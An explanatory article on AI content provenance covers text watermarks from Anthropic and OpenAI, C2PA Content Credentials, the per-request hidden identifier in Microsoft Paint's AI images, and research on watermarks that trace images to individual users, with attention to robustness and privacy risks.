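Replacing a word weakens the mark because it removes that word's score and changes the scores of the words that follow, which the program calculated from the original wording. Suppose each score depends on a word and the four words before it. If an editor replaces 10% of the words at random, about 59% of the scores remain intact (0.9⁵). If the editor replaces 25%, about 24% do. The surplus of 25 ones in the example would shrink to about 15 in the first case and about 6 in the second, and a surplus of 6 is within the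 range of chance.

Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive light editing, and says that replacing every word will remove it. When Claude proofreads a person's text, nearly all the words are still the person's, and Claude's corrections may be too few for the detector to find the mark.

If Claude translates a person's letter, the whole translation has the mark, because Claude chooses every word of it. The marked words disappear when someone translates Claude's text by other means.

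### Involvement is not authorship

The detector measures how many of a text's words Claude chose, which is a poor guide to who did the thinking. If a doctor writes a long account of a new treatment in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation could give a strong positive result even though every idea and observation came from the doctor. An article written entirely by Claude could give a negative result if someone rewords it, although Claude supplied the whole argument.

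Anthropic accepts this limit, saying that a detected mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or "heavily edited" it. Claude may also have summarised somebody else's work, and people may have cut, changed or combined the text afterwards. A positive result for a report does not show which paragraphs came from Claude, who asked for them or whether the facts are right. Anthropic adds that the mark does not affect who owns the text or who is legally responsible for it.

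As with pictures, a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. It may have come from an older Claude model, before Anthropic added watermarks, or from another company's AI, whose watermark would need a different key to detect.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI had an unreleased text watermark by 2024. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company considered it "trivial" to get around, for instance by having another AI model rewrite the text. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in English as a second language.

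On 5 October 2026, the company announced a new system called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Like SynthID-Text, textGrain uses a key and the preceding words to influence which word the model picks, and adds no hidden characters. Xiang Li, lead author of its technical paper, explained the method to a Chinese science newspaper in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026). Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, while the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but any one key creates a preference that the detector can look for.

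The designers measure how much randomness the watermark removes in bits of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit. In Li's example, the watermark shifts the odds to 70–30, which leaves about 0.88 bits, a loss of about 0.12. A method that fixes the word would remove the whole bit, and the model would give the same answer each time. OpenAI sets a limit on this loss in textGrain. A higher limit allows a stronger mark but leaves less variety when people ask the same question again.

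Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives figures for the limits described above. OpenAI set its detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of unmarked passages. On text about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. In a separate test described by Fan, on 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

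A 1% false alarm rate can still produce many mistakes. If ChatGPT wrote 50 of 1,000 short essays, a detector with these rates would find about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, so about one in five flags would be wrong.

OpenAI has been more selective than Anthropic about where it adds a text watermark. It planned to introduce textGrain over the following weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. API customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models.

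| | Claude | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Company's own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| API | Marked for supported models | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| Who can use the text detector | Eligible organisations, including police, media and universities | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
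| Statement about identity | The mark and its key hold no information about the user, organisation or chat | The detector does not identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations |

OpenAI grants access to its text detector case by case. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, suggests that a newsroom could apply if it met the company's criteria. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a checker for images and audio that anyone can use. OpenAI has not made the text detector public because it might miss watermarks or report them in text that has none.

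Anthropic's statement about identity covers what the watermark contains, while OpenAI's, as Rijo reports it, covers what the detector shows. A detector could give only a yes or no even if the watermark held an account number. Li's description of textGrain doesn't suggest that it does, since the calculation uses only a key and the surrounding words. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let outsiders study the method, but they would still need to know how OpenAI assigns its keys to be sure that no user has a separate one.

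## Content Credentials: signed records of origin

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin, usually stored in the file as metadata, which is data kept alongside the picture or sound itself. They can hold far more information than a text watermark, which gives only statistical evidence of where a text came from. For example, they can record which tool made a file, when, and how people edited it afterwards.

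The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of mainly technology and news companies, publishes the standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard draws on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to add the credentials. AI image generators add them too, so the same kind of record can be an authenticity mark on a photograph and an origin mark on an AI picture.

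### How a camera signs a photograph

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions. They may cover the camera model, the time and the place, and may include a thumbnail.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the image. This is a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the image changes. The camera stores the hash as another assertion, called the hard binding, which ties the record to this one file.
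3. It hashes each assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, and embeds this in the file.

To check the photograph, a program called a validator repeats the calculations. If someone has retouched the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. If someone has changed the place in the record, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and rewriting the claim to fit would invalidate the signature.

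The validator also has to establish whose key made the signature. It reads a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular signer, and checks whether that authority can be traced to one on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers check websites in a similar way. A forger could create a key, label it "Leica" and sign a fake photograph with it. The hashes and signature would be correct, but the certificate could not be traced to an authority on the trust list.

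### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that the signer's key signed this record, and that nobody has since changed the record or the part of the file that the hash covers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, objects that the hash can exclude parts of the file. The hash has to exclude the manifest, which can't contain a hash of itself, but a tool may also exclude ordinary metadata. C2PA requires tools to ensure that changes to the excluded parts cannot alter how software interprets the file. The critique argues that a validator should detect any change at all.

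Even with complete coverage, credentials would not show that a picture is true. If actors stage a robbery and someone photographs it with a C2PA camera, the signature is as valid as it would be for a real robbery. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a different system for verifying photographs. A genuine picture can also have a false caption. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) therefore treats credentials as evidence of how someone produced a file, and calls for separate evidence of the event. C2PA also says in its explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is accurate.

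The signer vouches for only part of what is in the file. The claim has one list for assertions that the signer stands behind and another for those from elsewhere, such as a description typed in by a user. C2PA gives the example of a GPS location in a photograph's ordinary metadata. The hash may protect that location from later changes, but the signer is not responsible for its accuracy unless it also puts the location in the first list.

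### The signer is not the photographer

The signature normally belongs to the company whose hardware or software made the record, as CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. If a reporter edits a picture in Photoshop, Adobe's signature identifies Adobe but not the reporter.

Earlier versions of the standard had fields in the record for people's names. C2PA removed these in January 2024 and left personal identity to extensions. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) publishes one that lets a person or organisation prove they control a digital identity, such as an online account, and state their role in making the file. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) describes the change as shifting identity outside the core specification. The name can still end up in the same manifest as the other information about the file.

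A signature can also narrow the search for a person without naming anyone. If a manufacturer gives each camera its own certificate, anyone can tell which photographs came from the same camera, much as the yellow dots link pages to one printer. A certificate shared by thousands of cameras would not link photographs to a single camera.

Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency and wants to show the agency's name but stay anonymous. The agency also doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer from the signature, because a government could then force it to do so. One proposed solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a way of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The photographer could prove that a trusted authority had issued their certificate without showing it. Paquin reports promising early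 prototypes but says the method needs more experiments.

### Required and optional information

The table follows version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025. C2PA has since released version 2.4.

| Part of a standard record | Status | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random number for the manifest | Required | Which record this is |
| Identifier for this version of the file | Required | Which version this is |
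| Name of the hardware or software | Required | The product used |
| Action: "created" or "opened" | Required | Whether the file is new or came from an earlier one |
| Hard binding | Required, exactly one | Whether the file has changed |
| Signature and certificate | Required | The signing company or device |
| Trusted time-stamp | Recommended | When the signature existed |
| Place, title, thumbnail and similar details | Optional | Where someone made the file and what it shows |
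| Soft binding | Optional | How to find a stored copy of the record |
| Personal identity | Optional, through an extension | A name or account |

C2PA therefore requires a unique number but not a name. The manifest number has 122 random bits, enough for about 5 × 10³⁶ different values, so two records are extremely unlikely to share one. When the file is an AI image, this number is a generation identifier. It isn't hidden, and deleting the metadata removes it.

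### How redaction works

C2PA's explainer describes a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. Before passing it on, the organisation wants to remove information about the person who filmed it. Its editing software adds a new manifest to the file and either deletes the sensitive assertion from the old one or overwrites it with zeros. The new manifest lists the type of information removed, so a court can see that something was taken out but not what it contained.

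The original signature still passes the check because it covers the list of hashes, which hasn't changed. The software isn't allowed to redact the record of actions or the hard binding, since viewers need them to follow the file's history and test whether the file has changed.

The old claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion, which could reveal the name. Someone with twenty suspects could write out the assertion with each name, hash each version and look for a match. The specification lets tools mix random data into an assertion before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical if the tool deletes the random data along with the name.

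### From creation to screenshot to recovery

Removing a whole record is much easier than altering one unnoticed. OpenAI says that ordinary steps such as uploading, resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can strip or break the metadata. C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal. As a remedy, it suggests soft bindings, which are watermarks or content fingerprints that lead to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

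Suppose an AI service generates a picture. The service chooses a random number to identify the picture's manifest and hides that number in the pixels as a watermark. It hashes the picture after adding the watermark, because the watermark changes the pixels and an earlier hash would no longer match. It then signs the manifest, embeds it in the file, and puts a copy in a manifest repository, which other programs can search.

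The customer posts the picture online, where a reader takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend. The screenshot is a new file containing only what was on the screen, so it lacks the record. But the friend's browser detects the watermark, reads the number and uses it to retrieve the matching record from the repository. The record contains the service's name, the time and the information that AI made the picture. C2PA (2024) presented this kind of browser-based recovery in slides.

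The recovered record is weaker evidence than the embedded one. Its signature still shows that nobody has changed the record, but the hash no longer matches because the screenshot is a different file. Somebody could have added a sinking ship to the harbour before sending the picture on. If the record includes a thumbnail, the friend can compare it with the screenshot by eye. The specification does not allow tools to use a soft binding in place of a hard one.

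### Why recovery can require a unique number

A watermark that means only "made by this service" would match every picture in the repository. A 30-bit watermark could number a billion records, but only if someone assigns the numbers without repeats. If separate tools chose them at random, two files out of about 39,000 would probably share a number. Manifest numbers are long enough to avoid this problem, and SynthID's 136-bit version could hold one, with little room left for error correction.

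The picture in the harbour example carries a hidden number unique to one act of generation, so the mark is a tracking watermark even though nobody meant to track the customer. If the service also keeps a lookup record, it can trace the friend's screenshot to the customer. Microsoft uses a soft binding in Paint and Photos.

A content fingerprint avoids putting a number in the picture, but a fingerprint search may return a near-duplicate instead of the right picture. A successful search leads to the same stored record as the watermark would, so using a fingerprint doesn't make the customer anonymous to whoever runs the repository.

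### OpenAI's two marks

Another way to deal with screenshots, besides recovering the full record, is to add a watermark. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it began adding SynthID watermarks as well. According to OpenAI's help page, the Content Credential can include the tool that created a file, the time and other parts of its history. SynthID signals only that the image came from OpenAI's tools.

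While the metadata is intact, a viewer can read both the Content Credential and the SynthID watermark. A screenshot removes the Content Credential, but if SynthID survives, OpenAI's public checker can still confirm the source. The time and editing history are lost unless someone has another copy with its metadata intact. The watermark doesn't preserve these details, but OpenAI can use the same one in every image, since confirming the source does not require a unique number.

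It is less clear whether it does so. OpenAI describes a signal that its checker either finds or doesn't, and mentions no number for each image, though SynthID can carry one. OpenAI says the checker does not identify who created the content, but as with textGrain, that statement covers only the checker's results. An intact Content Credential has its own manifest number, which OpenAI could match to an account if it kept a record of both.

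### WITNESS's concerns about sources and journalists

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, helped develop the C2PA standard. WITNESS (2021) argued that using such tools should be optional, should not depend on identity and should not become a legal or practical requirement for being trusted. In July 2026, it published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses seven scenarios to explore what could go wrong.

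*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes an example about a documentary filmmaker. Her distributors require C2PA software, which asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, it adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in a settings panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name, even though she has not used AI.

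The scenario is invented, and it depends on the software company choosing a careless default. But it requires no attack on the standard, since the CAWG extension is meant to carry names. WITNESS describes other risks that arise even if every tool works as designed:

- A government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry credentials. The specification would need no changes.
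- Someone could copy months of records from a repository and use the times, places and device identifiers to map an activist photographer's movements, even if no single record was sensitive.
- Checking a file could leave a record of who looked at it. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* summarises a scenario in which someone is denied a role for verifying content that the government disapproves of.

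C2PA had already identified some of these dangers. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the risks that someone could track people who open provenance data stored online, or search that data for everything recorded in a particular area. WITNESS still supports the technology. Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, who presented the report, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" in the organization's *Trustworthy by Design* and asked for safeguards against misuse.

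### C2PA's principles and the people who store the records

C2PA answers many of these concerns in its guiding principles. The specifications must not require anyone's identity, and must let people permanently remove sensitive information rather than just hide it. Tools must explain what they will record, obtain users' informed consent and give them control over any identity information in the record. The specifications also must not force companies to store records online.

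The filmmaker's software would violate the rules on consent and control. Her file would still pass validation, because a validator tests hashes, signatures and certificates but can't test whether she consented. C2PA's principles also can't stop a government from demanding names that the standard leaves optional.

Where a repository exists, much of the remaining risk depends on its operator, who decides how long to keep records, who can search them, whether to log those searches and whether to store account names alongside manifest numbers. The operator may also receive court orders for the data. An earlier version of C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommended making soft bindings opt-in, which would let a photographer avoid creating these records.

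C2PA warns in the newer version that a soft binding may undo a redaction by leading back to an earlier manifest that still contains the removed information. If the footage of police violence had a watermark, the human rights organisation could remove the defender's name from its own copy while the repository kept the original record. Anyone able to read the watermark and search the repository could recover the name. To protect the defender, the repository would also have to delete its copy or restrict access to it.

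## Microsoft Paint and Photos: a different number in every image

Microsoft Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, can generate pictures from a written prompt. Xusheng Li found in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (2026) that Paint hides a number in the pixels of each picture it generates on the user's computer. The number comes from a Microsoft server and is different for every request. Paint also puts the number in the picture's metadata, as part of its Content Credentials. If someone removes the metadata, the copy in the pixels may remain. Photos, the Windows program for viewing and organising pictures, has a similar system.

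Li, a software developer, had only wanted to know how Paint generated images, and expected it to send the whole job to a remote server. Instead, Paint's folder contained AI models that run on the user's own machine, along with a file called Watermarker.dll. Paint can add a visible logo to AI pictures, but at 1.67 MB the file was unusually large for that task. Anthropic had just announced Claude's text watermark, which helped prompt Li to look for a hidden mark. Li used an AI coding assistant to examine the compiled program and found a second function, which writes a message into the pixels.

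### From prompt to marked picture

Suppose someone asks Paint for a harbour at night. The computer is a Copilot+ PC, Microsoft's name for machines with a chip fast enough to run such AI models. Li's analysis, together with reports on it by the security news site CyberInsider and by Office Watch, in *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag*, gives this sequence:

1. Paint sends the prompt and the chosen style to a Microsoft server for moderation, which means checking for content that Microsoft does not allow.
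2. The server returns a revised prompt and two identifiers, named promptGenerationId and watermarkId.
3. An AI model on the computer generates the picture.
4. The software checks the result for unsafe content.
5. Watermarker.dll writes the watermarkId into the pixels.
6. Paint attaches Content Credentials containing the same watermarkId to the saved file. According to Office Watch, the finished picture goes to Microsoft for signing.

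Generating the picture locally therefore doesn't keep the prompt private. Paint's image generator also doesn't work offline, since the program needs the server's reply before it can start.

The watermarkId is a GUID, or globally unique identifier, a type of number that Windows uses to label many things. At 16 bytes, or 128 bits, it is long enough to number every request, computer or person, so its length does not show which of these it identifies. CyberInsider reports that Li reproduced Paint's requests to the moderation server, and describes the watermarkId the server assigns as unique to one request. That makes it a generation identifier, and because Paint hides it in the picture, the mark is a tracking watermark.

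Two harbour pictures from the same account have different numbers, so a stranger who reads both numbers cannot tell from them that the pictures share a source. Office Watch reports, however, that Paint sends Microsoft's server the previous promptGenerationId with each new request, which lets the server connect consecutive prompts.

### What the 144-bit message contains

Watermarker.dll adds two bytes to the identifier before writing it into the picture:

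| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed byte | 8 bits | Always 4C in hexadecimal, or 76 |
| Identifier | 128 bits | The watermarkId from the server |
| Checksum | 8 bits | A number calculated from the identifier |

To calculate the checksum, the program adds up the identifier's 16 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. If the bytes add up to 2,000, the checksum is 208, because 2,000 is 7 × 256 + 208. A detector that misreads one byte of the identifier will get a different remainder, which exposes the mistake. But two mistakes can cancel out, for example if one byte is 3 too high and another is 3 too low.

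The fixed byte and the checksum also help a detector reject unmarked pictures. If it read 144 random bits from such a picture, both would be correct about once in 65,536 attempts. Even then, the identifier would almost certainly not be one that Microsoft had issued. If Microsoft had issued a trillion random identifiers, the chance of matching one would be less than one in a trillion trillion. For the same reason, a misread identifier would almost certainly match no record, rather than another customer's.

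The encoder places each bit of the message in the picture at least three times. This repetition helps correct errors, which the checksum can only detect. If a detector read each copy of a bit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote over three copies would raise its chance of reading the whole message correctly from about 24% to about 96%.

In a test on an artificial 512-by-512-pixel picture, the mark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels, or 74%. Office Watch calls these changes "not subtle" but also says that nobody will see them. The count shows how widely the encoder spreads the message but gives little indication of how much any one pixel changed.

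### The logo setting does not control the hidden mark

Paint can add a visible mark, a small Copilot logo in the bottom right corner, when the user saves the picture. The settings for this logo are "Never", "Always" and "Ask every time". The hidden mark is already in the pixels before the user saves, so choosing "Never" doesn't affect it.

A user could easily miss this distinction. Microsoft uses "watermark" in its Microsoft 365 help pages to mean something people can see or hear, such as the Copilot icon. It also tells workplace customers that it adds information to the metadata of AI content even when the content has no watermark. Someone who read that sentence would learn about the metadata but have no reason to suspect a number in the pixels.

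If Paint cannot embed the number, it reports an error and the user gets no picture. Photos has the same kind of mark in its Image Creator and Restyle Image features. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that when embedding fails in Photos, the program logs the error and returns the picture anyway. A picture from Photos may therefore occasionally have no hidden number.

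### The same number in the Content Credentials

In one Paint file that Li examined, the Content Credentials listed the number embedded in the pixels beside the name com.microsoft.invismark.1. The entry describes the watermark as a soft binding for recovering lost provenance records. It also lets anyone who inspects the record read the number without a watermark detector, as long as the metadata is intact.

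Paint saves AI pictures only in formats that can keep the record (PNG, JPEG, GIF and its own .paint format). Office Watch points out that taking a screenshot or converting the file to BMP removes the record. Neither step reliably removes the hidden mark.

Office Watch also says that Content Credentials contain no information that could be traced to a user, but it reports that they contain the same identifier it calls a personal tracking tag. If Microsoft can trace the number in the pixels, it can also trace the same number in the metadata.

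### InvisMark, the published method

C2PA keeps a list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods that the records can name. Microsoft's entry for com.microsoft.invismark.1, dated 12 October 2025, covers images and video and links to a paper by its Responsible AI team.

In *InvisMark*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural encoder and decoder on distorted pictures, as Google did for SynthID. The encoder takes a message and a smaller copy of the picture and produces a faint pattern. The program then enlarges this pattern and adds it to the original. Every 200 training steps, they identified the two kinds of distortion, such as cropping or compression, that did the most damage and concentrated on those.

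The team tested the method on 900 high-resolution images from a standard collection and 900 images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with a 100-bit message in each. The decoder read more than 97% of the bits correctly after every type of distortion.

A longer version holds 256 bits, enough for a 128-bit identifier and an error-correcting code. After strong JPEG compression of the DALL·E 3 images, the decoder read 97.7% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, a 128-bit identifier without error correction would survive intact only about 5% of the time at that accuracy. With error correction, the full identifier was recovered 92.7% of the time. The mark typically changed brightness by about one step on a scale of 0 to 255, although faint traces sometimes showed in plain areas such as a clear sky.

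### Paint's encoder appears to be a different method

Paint's records use the InvisMark name, but the encoder that Li described does not match the paper.

| | InvisMark in the paper | The encoder in Paint |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 100 bits in the main tests, 256 in the longer version | 144 bits |
| Protection for the identifier | A code that can repair errors | A checksum that can only reveal them, plus repeated copies |
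| Placing the message | A neural network produces a pattern for the whole picture | The program counts how often it has placed each bit |
| Picture size | The network works on a reduced copy | The program rounds the usable width and height down to multiples of eight |

Rounding to multiples of eight suggests that Paint's encoder works on small square blocks, as JPEG compression does. Xu and colleagues presented their neural network as an improvement on older techniques of that general kind. Paint's four AI model files do not appear to contain the missing network. Judging by the inputs and outputs Li lists, the models select objects or edit parts of a picture, and none takes a watermark message.

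Microsoft may use the InvisMark name for a group of methods, or it may have written a simpler encoder that runs quickly on home computers. Either way, the 256-bit capacity and 97% accuracy describe the published system and may not apply to Paint. Office Watch writes that Paint's mark "was built to survive ordinary editing". Repeating each bit is consistent with that aim, but Office Watch cites no test of how well the mark survives.

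### From a number to a name

Li showed that Microsoft's server issues an identifier for a request and that Paint hides it in the resulting picture. Office Watch calls the mark a "per user tracking tag", but the number changes with each request, so it is not assigned to a user. The label may still be right in the sense that Microsoft can look up the user from the number, but that is an inference about records Li could not see.

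On a security forum, nicolaasjan, in *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, reposted a news report that made the condition explicit: Microsoft could in theory identify people if it associates each prompt with the user who sent it. To get from a picture to a name, Microsoft would need:

- the number, from intact Content Credentials or from a detector that can read the pixels;
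- a record connecting that number to a request;
- a record connecting the request to an account, device or internet address;
- details connecting the account or device to a person.

All of these records would have to exist at the time of the search. Microsoft's server receives the prompt and issues the number in the same exchange, so at that moment Microsoft has the information for the second record. It is unknown whether Microsoft saves the prompt and the number together.

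There is better evidence for the third. Office Watch reports that Paint's image generator, Cocreator, requires a Microsoft account and an internet connection even when the picture is generated locally. Two years earlier, Microsoft told users in *New AI experiences for Paint and Notepad begin rolling out* (2024) that they would also have to sign in to use a related feature, generative fill, which adds objects to part of a picture.

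Microsoft also acknowledges collecting user and device identifiers along with prompts, to prevent and monitor abuse, so it could probably connect a recent prompt to an account. The available evidence does not show whether the hidden number could be used to find that prompt, or for how long.

Deleting the table of hidden numbers might not be enough to protect the user. If the Content Credentials show when the picture was made, Microsoft could search its prompt logs for requests made at that time, and perhaps only a few would be for a harbour at night.

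Even complete records would identify the account behind a request, and the picture under investigation may have come from somewhere else. Xu and colleagues showed that their own watermark could be copied from one picture to another. They subtracted an original picture from its marked copy to isolate the hidden pattern, then added the pattern to an unrelated picture. The decoder still read 97.6% of the bits correctly.

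Paint may be open to a simpler forgery. Its encoder is on every user's computer, and the function Li found takes a picture and a 16-byte number as inputs. In principle, someone could read the number from a stranger's Content Credentials and write it into a damaging picture. Anyone who looked up the number would then be led to the stranger, resulting in false attribution.

Xu and colleagues propose storing a content fingerprint in the provenance record and rejecting any picture that doesn't match it. That would expose a forged harbour scene, as long as the investigator could retrieve the original record and checked the picture against it.

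### Microsoft's disclosures

When Cocreator was new in 2024, Microsoft said that online services filtered its content and that the company did not store input or generated images. This does not rule out sending a finished picture to a server for signing, since the server can sign the file and then delete it. It also does not rule out Microsoft keeping the prompt, the account identifier and the watermark number.

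| Subject | What Microsoft discloses |
|---|---|
| Online moderation | Yes |
| Collection of prompts with user and device identifiers | Yes, for preventing abuse |
| Content Credentials in AI pictures | Yes |
| The same unique number in the record and the pixels | No, according to Office Watch |
| The moderation server's role in issuing it | No, according to Office Watch |
| How long Microsoft can match a number to a prompt | No published period, according to Office Watch |
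| Who can search for a match | No published rule, according to Office Watch |

The news report that nicolaasjan reposted is slightly less critical of Microsoft, saying that the company had disclosed the watermarking in its documentation for Paint and Photos without giving details. CyberInsider said the moderation server's role was "less clearly disclosed" than the filtering and the credentials. By either account, users could not have learned from Microsoft that each image contained a different number.

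The articles by CyberInsider, Office Watch and Tom's Hardware include no reply from Microsoft to Li's findings. Tom's Hardware nevertheless wrote that the mark was "merely" for identifying AI images. That is plausible, but identifying AI images would not by itself require a different number in every picture.

### Recovering provenance or tracing abuse

The number could be used to recover lost provenance records. Xu and colleagues designed InvisMark for this purpose, and contrasted it with earlier watermarks meant to identify users. Paint's Content Credentials label the number as a soft binding, which is consistent with that purpose. In February 2026, Microsoft also published a report evaluating signed records, watermarks and content fingerprints together.

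Recovery explains why each image has a unique number, but it does not require the moderation server to issue that number, because Paint could choose a random 128-bit number itself with almost no risk of a repeat. Issuing the number when Microsoft checks the prompt would make abuse easier to trace. If an illegal picture appeared online, Microsoft could read its number, find the prompt and suspend the account. This is consistent with the company's stated reason for collecting user identifiers with prompts.

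The server's role also has innocent explanations. Paint already has to contact the server, so adding a number to the reply takes little extra work. And if Microsoft only wanted to find the prompt, it could more simply have put the promptGenerationId in the picture. Using a second identifier suggests that its engineers had some reason to keep provenance separate from moderation, though Microsoft can easily match the two identifiers if it saves them together.

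A public recovery service would support the provenance explanation. C2PA's list has a field for such a service's address, but Microsoft's entry omits it. This is weak evidence against recovery, because only nine of the 57 entries give an address. Adobe's entries also omit it, even though Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a service that uses the number in a watermark to find the matching record.

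Recovery is the better documented purpose, but the two uses do not exclude each other. The same number could lead a member of the public to a provenance record and a Microsoft investigator to an account. Several kinds of evidence would help to establish which of these happens:

- **A recovery test.** Someone could make a picture in Paint, remove its metadata and submit it to a Microsoft lookup service. If the original record came back, the number would have a working provenance use. A failed search would not rule out an internal one.
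- **Numbers for rejected prompts.** A prompt that fails moderation produces no picture and needs no provenance record. If the server still issued and stored a watermarkId for it, that would suggest a use in monitoring requests.
- **The database itself.** An auditor could check whether Microsoft stores the watermarkId with an account identifier, only with the Content Credential, or not at all. The deletion schedule would show how long any connection lasts.
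- **Access logs and legal requests.** A court filing in which Microsoft named a customer from a Paint watermark would prove that tracing is possible. Internal logs could show whether moderation staff search for the numbers routinely.

Outsiders can try the recovery test and check what the server returns for a rejected prompt. They depend on Microsoft, an auditor or a court for the rest.

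## Watermarks built to identify the user

The number that Paint hides changes with every request, but researchers have also designed watermarks that stay the same in everything one user makes. A company could then trace a picture to an account without keeping a record of each request. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving each user a copy of an image generator with its own built-in 48-bit signature. A year later, a team at Duke University did what it called the first systematic study of tracing AI content to individual users.

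### The Duke design

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, propose the following system:

1. When someone signs up, the company assigns them a string of 64 bits and stores it in a database.
2. Whenever that user generates a picture, an encoder hides the string in it.
3. To trace a picture found elsewhere, a decoder reads 64 bits from it.
4. The company compares these bits with every user's string. If the closest string matches in at least 90% of positions, the company concludes that its AI made the picture and attributes it to that user.

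Ninety per cent of 64 is 57.6, so at least 58 bits must match and at most six can be wrong.

Because the system tolerates errors, no two users should have similar strings. If Ana's and Ben's strings differed in only two places, two misread bits could turn Ana's picture into Ben's. Ideally, each new user would get the string that differs most from all the existing ones, but no one knows a fast way to find it. One exact method took more than eight hours to produce 16 strings.

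Jiang and colleagues use a shortcut, a program that starts with a random string, finds the existing string it most resembles, and tries flipping bits the two have in common. If a limited search finds nothing different enough, the program accepts a slightly closer match and tries again. This takes about 24 milliseconds per user. In their test, any two of the resulting strings differed in at least 17 places. For Ana's picture to count as Ben's, the decoder would therefore have to misread at least 11 of the bits where their strings differ.

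### Test results

In its main test, the team simulated 100,000 users and hid each user's string in 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2. The team shrank the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels, far smaller than most pictures people share. The system correctly traced more than 94% of unedited pictures for every user, and at least 98% for more than 99.9% of users. It matched almost none of 1,000 unmarked images to a user.

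A decoder trained only on unedited pictures was inaccurate on pictures that had undergone ordinary changes such as compression. Training on edited pictures largely fixed this, although accuracy began to fall once the JPEG quality setting dropped below 90. An attacker with a copy of the decoder could remove the mark without visibly harming the picture. An attacker who could only submit pictures to the detector had to noticeably spoil the picture to defeat it.

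The 2024 paper includes a smaller test on text. A later version, *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Images*, covers only images.

### What later work changed

In *CLaW*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a 48-bit message to an image during the last tenth of the generator's steps. Their system checks along the way whether the message is readable and strengthens it if not. They tested whether images could be traced to one of a million simulated users after common edits. The Duke team had also tested with a million users, but only on unedited images.

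Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEMARK*, tested watermarks against AI editors that redraw parts of a picture in response to instructions such as "make the hair blond", which the Duke team had not done. They used an existing watermark, RoSteALS, to give each of 100 users a different message. The decoder identified the right user 97.5% of the time after one AI editor had changed the pictures, but only 24.9% of the time after another had made changes of about the same size. Wu and colleagues then trained a new watermark on a particular editor's output. It worked better with several editors, but they tested it only on pictures from the collections used in training.

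| Study | Simulated users | Correctly traced |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 100,000 | 98% unedited; 40% after cropping, brightening and compression |
| Jiang and colleagues | 100,000 | More than 94% unedited, even for the worst-off user |
| Song and colleagues | 1,000,000 | At least 99.8% unedited; 96–98% on average after common edits |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 | 87.5% after an AI edit |

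These studies used different pictures and edits, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Even a low tracing rate per picture may be enough to identify someone who posts often. If each picture has a 40% chance of being traced and the results are independent, the chance of tracing at least one of three is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

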